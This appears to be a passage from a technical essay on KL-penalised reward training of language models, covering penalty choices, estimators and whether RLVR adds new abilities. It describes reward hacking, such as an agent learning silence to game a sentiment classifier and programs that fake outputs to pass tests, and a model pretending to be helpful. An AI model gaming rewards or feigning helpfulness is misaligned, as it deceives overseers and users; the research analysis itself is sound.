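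No real language model is an ideal imitator of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mistral's base model Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral playing the student. A sentiment classifier rewarded the teacher for positive replies from the student. They limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to either 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode.

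When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used much of the allowed divergence, but after them Mixtral also predicted silence, so continuing added very little. The agent also switched from double to single spacing between turns, which fitted more rewards into an episode. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behavior with less success. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 84.7% of those with the 10-nat agents.

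The budget of 20 nats averages less than 0.08 nats per token. In longer episodes with the same total budget, silence was at least as common. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model's behaviour can change completely while its average divergence per token stays small, and that adopting a simple pattern requires little divergence.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the larger argument. Silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded, but the theorem relies on reward-seeking behaviour being simple in general, which Cohen and colleagues say they haven't verified. They also argue that fewer than one in 22,000 real teachers would behave like this, which would make the agent further from real teachers than from Mixtral, but that figure is a plausible guess.

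Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the humans' behaviour and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If one of the explanations is correct, an action the humans would never take gets a probability of zero, and taking it would incur an infinite penalty. The resulting probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a human for help. In theory, these requests become rare over time. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator for language.

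### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

A simpler change is to replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(y)² / π0(y) − 1

The chi-squared divergence is the average of the ratio π(y)/π0(y) over the trained model's answers, minus one. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, so it grows much more slowly when a rare text becomes common. Moving 1% of the output to the one-in-a-billion exploit gives a KL of only 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

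The optimum changes too. With a penalty of γ times the chi-squared divergence, it is

π(y) = π0(y) · max( 0, r(y) − c ) / (2γ)

where c is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's probability now rises in proportion to its reward above a cut-off, where a KL penalty makes it rise exponentially. If the exploit has a reward of 100 and every other answer has 0, the optimum at γ = 1 makes the exploit 51 times as common as before, or about one answer in 20 million. With a KL penalty at β = 1, the optimum gives almost nothing else.

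This penalty also comes with a guarantee that doesn't require light tails. If the errors in the reward have a standard deviation of σ under the reference model, their average can rise by at most σ√χ². *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the chi-squared divergence to prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the reference model's behaviour, and measure both rewards in standard deviations. Then

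true gain ≥ [ proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) χ² ) ] / ρ

If a proxy has correlation ρ with the true reward, it equals ρ times the true reward plus an unrelated part of size √(1 − ρ²). The chi-squared divergence limits how much that part can contribute. With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.38. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this result and notes that the penalty should therefore be stronger when the correlation is weaker. However, developers rarely know the correlation.

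In tests on several environments designed to study reward hacking, chi-squared penalties were less sensitive to the choice of coefficient than KL penalties and often led to higher true reward. These penalties applied to how often an agent reaches each situation and takes each action there. For a single written answer, this amounts to a penalty on the whole text.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds the chi-squared divergence to training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The paper bounds how much worse the trained model can be than any model chosen for comparison, and the bound is tighter when the reference model already covers that model's answers well. The trained model can therefore be nearly as good as the best alternative that stays close to the reference model, but this isn't guaranteed for alternatives that rely on answers the reference model very rarely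 gives.

The protection comes with that limitation because a chi-squared penalty suppresses rare good answers along with rare exploits. In the cipher example, where the reference model finds the solution one time in a million, the optimum under a KL penalty with β = 0.05 is right 99.8% of the time. With a chi-squared penalty, even γ = 0.01 yields the solution only about once in 20,000 answers. To reach 90%, γ would have to fall to about 0.0000006, and the exploit with a reward of 100 would then make up about 9% of the output on its own prompt.

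Intermediate penalties are meant to balance these risks. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the Rényi divergence, a family that includes the KL divergence as a limiting case and log(1 + χ²) as another member. The 1% exploit measures 11.5 nats under log(1 + χ²), compared with 0.15 under KL. They prove that Rényi penalties keep the reward finite for a class of heavy-tailed rewards, and report that in their experiments the proxy and gold rewards agreed better with these penalties than with a KL penalty.

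In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) choose the penalty separately for each prompt when selecting among sampled answers. Their rule is more cautious when many answers score close to the maximum and less cautious when high scores are rare. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. They call the case with many near-maximum scores "heavy-tailed", but their rewards are bounded, so the term doesn't mean what it does in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

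Softening best-of-n has a similar purpose. The system can choose among the n answers at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always keeping the top one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds that always keeping the top answer works better when the reward is accurate, and that some softening works best when it isn't.

### When the reference model is the one at fault

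All these penalties rest on the assumption that improbable text is suspect. This assumption is sometimes wrong, because the reference model can give a common misconception a higher probability than the true answer. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes KL-regularised alignment as reweighting the responses that the reference model already supports, and those can include false and harmful ones.

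Suppose the reference model repeats a popular myth 95% of the time and gives the correct answer 5% of the time. If raters believe the myth too and score both answers equally, the optimum keeps the odds at 19 to 1 in favor of the myth for every β. Typicality bias would shift the odds further toward the myth. If the raters know better and score the correct answer 0.2 higher, the myth's higher probability under the reference model can still outweigh that difference. At β = 0.1, the optimum gives the correct answer only 28% of the time. The correct answer becomes more common than the myth only when β falls below 0.068.

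Lowering β to correct the myth weakens the protection against reward errors on other prompts. The compliment repeated forty times, with its mistaken reward advantage of 3, dominates the model's responses once β falls below about 0.145. A training run that uses one β for all prompts can't both prevent that exploit and make the correct answer more common than the myth. The developers need a more accurate reward or a better reference model.

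The two kinds of fault can also combine, when the reference model is more likely to write an exploit than a real solution. Suppose a user asks for a program, and an automatic check runs it on a few known inputs. The reference model might write a working program once in 100,000 attempts, but write a fake that looks up the expected outputs once in 1,000 attempts. Both pass the check and receive a reward of 1. The optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio of fakes to working programs, so 99% of the programs that pass are fakes at every β. The penalty is smaller for the exploit, because always writing the fake diverges from the reference model by 6.9 nats, while always writing the working program diverges by 11.5.

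## Whether trained models are still reweighted reference models

The calculation in which 99% of passing programs are fakes assumes a model at the exact optimum, where each answer's probability is its reference probability times a factor set by the reward. Real training may stop short of that optimum or produce a different model. Checking whether a trained model is a reweighted reference model takes care, because any model can be described as one if the factors are allowed to be anything.

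### Every model is optimal for some reward

Take any trained model π that gives only answers the reference model can produce, and solve the formula for the tilted distribution for the reward:

r(y) = β log( π(y) / π0(y) ) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the optimum. The rest, β log(π(y)/π0(y)), is the model's implied reward. Putting this reward back into the formula returns π exactly, so every such model is the tilted distribution for its own implied reward, even if its training went badly.

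Suppose training on the example with five answers has gone wrong and produced this model:

| Answer | Valid? | Reference model | Trained model | Implied reward (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |
| 2 | yes | 0.22 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| 3 | yes | 0.18 | 0.05 | −1.28 |
| 4 | no | 0.25 | 0.05 | −1.61 |
| 5 | no | 0.25 | 0.05 | −1.61 |

The check gave answers 1, 2 and 3 the same reward, but answer 3's implied reward is much closer to the invalid answers' than to answer 2's. This model is optimal for the implied reward, which nobody intended.

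The claim that a model is a reweighted reference model has content only if it means that the implied reward matches the intended one, which can be tested. If they match, a plot of log(π/π0) against the intended reward across the answers to one prompt should be a straight line with slope 1/β. With a yes-or-no reward, training should have made every correct answer more probable by the same factor.

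Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds on the same formula. It adjusts the language model until the answer that raters preferred has a higher implied reward than the one they rejected. The unknown β log Z cancels because both answers belong to the same prompt. Lambert describes an extra term that keeps the preferred answer probable in absolute terms, since the basic method only widens the gap between the two. For example, if the probability of the preferred answer falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and that of the rejected answer falls from 0.10 to 0.01, the gap in implied reward grows from zero to 1.6β, as intended. But 14% of the total probability has moved to answers that no rater compared, so their implied reward has risen on average.

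### The conditioning hypothesis

The tilted distribution is defined separately for each prompt, so it doesn't determine what a model will do with a new prompt that had no reward in training. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) discuss one possible answer, treating a pretrained model as a predictor of the text that its data collection would pick up. A prompt conditions the prediction on particular words, while reward training might condition it on a description, such as "text that meets the following criteria". They call this the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis and consider it "plausible, but uncertain".

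If the hypothesis is right, a trained model responds to a new prompt with what the pretrained model would expect under the same description. Developers could then aim for a description they consider safe and choose the reward to match. Hubinger and colleagues worry that the trained model might instead be an agent that pursues high reward, or that pursues some other goal and gets high reward as a means to it. Choosing a different description would give no assurance about such an agent. It could also match the tilted distribution exactly during training, so an exact match there wouldn't rule it out.

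Even if the hypothesis holds, the reward may fit more than one description. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a reward for helpfulness fits both text by a very helpful AI and text by an AI that is pretending to be helpful. Suppose the pretrained model assigns sincere helpers ten times the probability of pretenders, and both would write the same answers to every training prompt. Training then leaves the odds at ten to one, however long it continues. On a new prompt where the two would behave differently, the model acts as the pretender about 9% of the time.

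Some rewards don't correspond to a clear description. Rewarding a model for pictures of a cat amounts to conditioning on a cat, but rewarding it for pictures that people find beautiful might teach it about beauty, the raters' particular taste, or how to flatter them. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people how likely it is that an output has some yes-or-no property, and using the logarithm of their estimate as the reward. The reward is then a log-likelihood, as the Bayesian reading of KL-regularised training requires at β = 1.

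Their main objections to the hypothesis concern what goes on inside the network. A pretrained model must be able to predict people who plan and pursue goals, so it probably contains some machinery for planning. Reward training might first make the model predict a helpful agent, then remove everything except the planning machinery because the model no longer needs the rest. A second objection is that the right description may be complicated. When a prompt supplies the description, the weights don't have to store it, but after reward training they do. A simple goal, plus the ability to work out which answers earn reward, might take less storage.

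The second objection is strongest if training tends to find the simplest solution wherever it starts. If the starting point matters a lot, a model that began as a predictor is more likely to remain one. Hubinger and colleagues add that a KL penalty, or mixing pretraining text into reward training, would help keep the model a predictor by forcing it to stay capable of general prediction.

They also note that mode collapse clearly doesn't match the theory, and take it as a hint that trained models may depart from the optimum in other, more troubling ways. But they don't think mode collapse is necessarily bad for safety, because a pretrained model gives some probability to text that no human would write.

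Gao and colleagues found that an explicit penalty gave no better true quality than stopping training at the same divergence. Partly from this, Hubinger and colleagues inferred in January 2023 that it may not matter much how training keeps a model close to its reference, as long as it does. Since then, RLVR has become the main way to train models to reason, and developers using it have often removed the penalty.

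### What current recipes do with the penalty

*PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that three successors to GRPO (DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO) drop the KL term. Their developers argue that it may limit reasoning by holding the model too close to the reference. Lu and colleagues also leave it out of their own method and describe this as common practice. However, the KL penalty is still standard in training on human preferences.

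Other recipes keep a very weak penalty. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with open weights, used a β of 0.001. With a yes-or-no reward, that value multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴, at the optimum. A model that always gave an answer to which the reference model assigns a probability of one in a million would incur a penalty of only 0.014, compared with a reward of 1. The optimum is therefore effectively the filtered model, and the penalty hardly limits how far the model may move from the reference.

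Some developers also replace the reference model with the current model from time to time. If each round reaches its optimum, the second round tilts a distribution that the first has already tilted:

π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) × exp(r(y)/β) = π0(y) exp(2r(y)/β)

Two rounds at β therefore have the same optimum as one round at β/2, and ten rounds at β = 0.1 have the same optimum as one at β = 0.01. The published coefficient alone doesn't show how strongly a recipe ties the model to its original reference.

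Most of these algorithms also limit each update by "clipping", which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set percentage in one step. The change is measured from a recent version of the model, so clipping slows change but doesn't limit the total. If each step may raise a probability by 20%, a hundred steps could multiply it by about 80 million.

All of this concerns published training recipes. Companies that sell closed models mostly don't disclose their training settings, so the public evidence can't show how closely the best-known commercial assistants are tied to their reference models.

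### When the penalty isn't the one in the formula

Recipes that keep the penalty don't always optimise the objective they appear to. An exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible answer, so training programs estimate it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examine the two most common estimates. For a sampled token, let ρ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the trained model. The estimates are

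K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Both estimators give the right divergence on average. K3 is never negative and usually varies less, so researchers often prefer it. Suppose the reference model produces each of two tokens half the time, and the trained model produces the first 90% of the time.

| | First token | Second token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| K1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
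| K3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

The problem comes from how training uses the estimate. A program can subtract it from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity each update tries to reduce. Changing the model affects the KL divergence by altering both the log-ratio of each token and which tokens the model samples. Subtracting the estimate from the reward accounts only for the change in which tokens are sampled, and adding it to the loss accounts only for the change in log-ratios.

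For K1 the first effect averages to zero, because the probabilities always add up to one. Subtracting K1 from the reward therefore gives exactly the right gradient on average, while adding K1 to the loss contributes only noise. K3 gives the wrong gradient in either place. The table shows what can happen when a program subtracts K3 from the reward. The second token has become too rare, so a correct penalty should make it more likely. K1 does this by giving it a bonus of 1.61. K3 instead penalises the second token far more than the first, which makes it even rarer.

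Shah and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama model on mathematics with all four combinations and several values of β. With K3 in the reward, every run collapsed partly or completely. With K1 in the loss, some runs were unstable and the rest performed much like runs without a penalty. K3 in the loss, which GRPO popularized, was stable, but it amounts to a forward KL penalty on each token, so nothing in the objective pushes the model toward the tilted distribution, even if training goes perfectly.

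Training with K1 in the reward was stable and gave the best results. For the Qwen model at β = 0.05, it beat K3 in the loss by an average relative margin of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, the larger gain was on mathematics.

### What a stronger penalty does to accuracy

In both stable versions, Shah and colleagues found that accuracy fell as β rose. The penalty helped mainly in asynchronous training, where a model learns from answers that an older copy of itself produced. There, a β of 0.005 stabilised runs that were unstable without it.

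Huang, Wu and colleagues tested whether a penalty prevents a different problem, overfitting. They trained a Qwen mathematics model with DAPO until its accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked, then continued training from that point. Without a penalty, accuracy on the training problems kept rising while accuracy on AIME fell. The model was learning habits that worked on the training problems but not elsewhere. A flawed proxy doesn't explain the difference, because the same check was used for both sets of problems.

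They then added penalties measured from the peak model. Values of β up to 0.1 only delayed the fall. A value of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving. Measuring the penalty from the original base model made performance deteriorate rapidly.

A larger β sharply reduced KL(trained ‖ peak), which the penalty targets, but KL(peak ‖ trained) fell much more slowly. The trained model was therefore writing text that was probable under the peak model, but it had lost some of the peak model's other ways of solving problems. Huang, Wu and colleagues got better results by dropping the penalty and adding one correct answer from the reference model to each group of training samples.

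### Staying close without a penalty

A model can stay close to its reference even without the penalty. In reward training the model learns from its own answers, so each update starts from text it was already fairly likely to write. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this favours the solution nearest the reference among those that earn full reward.

Their argument starts from the fact that the filtered model is the closest fully valid model to the reference. Imagine training as a cycle:

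1. The current model writes a batch of answers.
2. The check discards the invalid ones.
3. The model shifts towards the distribution of those that remain.

If the model can represent any distribution, every round keeps the relative odds among valid answers, and the cycle ends at the filtered model. Shenfeld and colleagues extend this to models that can represent only some distributions. They state that policy-gradient training converges to the fully valid model with the smallest KL(π ‖ π0) if the reward is yes-or-no, the set of answers is finite, the set of possible models is convex and some further conditions hold. The set is convex if any mixture of two possible models is also a possible model, which need not be true for neural networks.

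The theorem can't apply to every form of policy-gradient training, because the exact gradient ascent that Sinha and colleagues analysed favours whichever valid answer is already most common. The theorem describes updates that behave like the filtering cycle, and practical algorithms only approximate that behaviour.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared ordinary training on example answers with GRPO that used a yes-or-no reward and no KL penalty. Across dozens of settings, GRPO improved the new skill while scores on unrelated tests barely changed. Models trained on examples reached similar accuracy only by losing older abilities.

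To find out why, they compared four methods on the science questions. Two trained the model on its own answers, and one of these used only the correct ones. The other two trained it on fixed answers, and one of these also used wrong answers as examples to avoid. At the same accuracy, both methods that used the model's own answers kept it closer to the original than the other two did. This counts against Lai and colleagues' (2025) explanation that the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from its use of wrong answers.

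Training could be run to completion on a much smaller task. A simple network had to indicate whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and it could answer with any digit of the right kind. The divergence from the original network on this task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about recognising clothes. The same relationship explained only 71% in the language models, so the 96% figure, which Lambert also quotes, shouldn't be applied to them.

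Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which fully correct labelling of the digits was closest to the original network. Training on examples from that labelling caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. By the identity for hard constraints, this labelling is the filtered model when the trained network comes first in the divergence. So reinforcement learning came closer to the filtered model than training on arbitrary correct labels did, but didn't reach it, even on a toy problem.

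The theorem and the measurements also use different directions of the KL divergence. The theorem puts the trained model first, while the best predictor of forgetting puts the original model first. The theorem's direction did almost as well on the digits, at 93%, but Huang, Wu and colleagues found that their penalty reduced one direction much faster than the other. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why divergence on a new task disrupts old abilities, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

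### New abilities or better odds

Reweighting can only change how often a model gives answers that the reference model could already give. If RLVR does nothing more, then a reference model with enough attempts should solve whatever the trained model solves. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

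1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen and Llama models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for programming and visual problems.

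Here is an invented case with two problems that shows how such a reversal can happen:

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

The trained model is far more reliable on A but has almost lost the ability to solve B.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the original model limits the reasoning of current RLVR models. Their finding that the trained models solve fewer problems over many samples is evidence against the exact optimum that the reweighting theory describes, even though their conclusion seems to support the theory. With a yes-or-no reward, the optimum adds 1/β to the log-odds of success on *every* prompt, so sampling from it can't do worse than sampling from the reference model for any number of samples k. A model that stops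 solving a problem the reference model could solve has moved away from the optimum for that problem.

Their trained models also fell short of the optimum. In one set of runs they removed the KL penalty, so a model at the optimum would have solved every training problem on the first attempt. Accuracy on the training problems rose only from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts declined. With each of six algorithms, the trained model's single-attempt accuracy was more than 40 points below the original model's success rate within 256 attempts. Training therefore achieved only part of the gain that filtering the original model's answers would have produced.

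Less varied output explains only some of the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the original's, and it still solved fewer problems than the original when given many attempts per problem. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 didn't help either. Single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same, but success within 128 attempts was much lower, even though the penalty is supposed to preserve variety.

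A model can reach the right number by luck after a wrong argument, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the original model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and for five of six AIME 2024 problems. Guessing is much less likely to work for programs that must pass a series of tests.

They also offer more direct evidence that the original model could already produce the trained model's reasoning. They measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the original model, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and found it as low as that of the original model's own more probable answers. This test covered only two problems, and perplexity can hide a crucial step that the original model would almost never take. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens depends on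 one idea, and the original model gives the token that introduces it a probability of one in a million. That token adds 13.8 nats to the total negative log-probability, or 0.014 per token, so it raises the perplexity by just 1.4%.

By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from a stronger model's written solutions scored well above the original at every k tested. This fits the account of why reward training keeps a model close to the original, since distillation supplies answers that the model would rarely or never have produced itself.

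The dispute isn't over. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* examined relatively small open models, and Yue and colleagues say that longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reward training can extend reasoning beyond the base model if the training problems come in a suitable order.

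The order could matter because easier problems can teach the model ideas that a harder one needs. Suppose a hard problem needs two ideas, and the original model has each of them one time in 1,000, independently. It solves the problem once in a million attempts, so training on that problem alone would almost never produce a reward. On easier problems that need only one of the ideas, the model would earn a reward about once in a thousand attempts. If training on those raises the probability of each idea to one half, the model solves the hard problem on a quarter of its attempts. The theory of reweighting on a single prompt does not predict this gain, because it comes from what the model has learned on other prompts.

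### Why failed attempts can't show that an answer was impossible

Finding a problem that the trained model solves and the original model fails on every attempt doesn't prove that training added a new ability, because repeated failures only put an upper limit on the original model's probability of success. After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, so 1,024 failures show that the success rate is probably below 0.3%.

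That is still consistent with reweighting. If the original model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has a 90% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. A model trained to the exact optimum at β = 0.1 would solve that problem 69% of the time. The model would appear to go from never solving the problem to usually solving it, even though training had only reweighted existing answers.

Drawing more samples lowers the limit but never brings it to zero, and the true probability isn't zero either, because a softmax gives every token some probability. Yue and colleagues note that with a large enough k, choosing tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution. The claim that the original model could already do something is therefore true of everything unless the number of attempts is specified. However, a sampler that cuts off the least likely tokens, as Yue and colleagues'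 did, can make some answers impossible.

The trained model's own answers make it possible to estimate much smaller probabilities than repeated failures do. The estimate is an average over those answers, where each correct answer contributes its reference probability divided by its probability under the trained model, and each wrong answer contributes zero. Its expected value is the reference model's valid mass, A, if the trained model can still produce every valid answer. At the exact optimum, all correct answers to a prompt have the same ratio, so a modest number of samples would be enough. In a real model the ratios vary, and the largest belong to correct answers that the trained model has almost stopped giving. These rarely appear in the sample, so the estimate will usually be too low.
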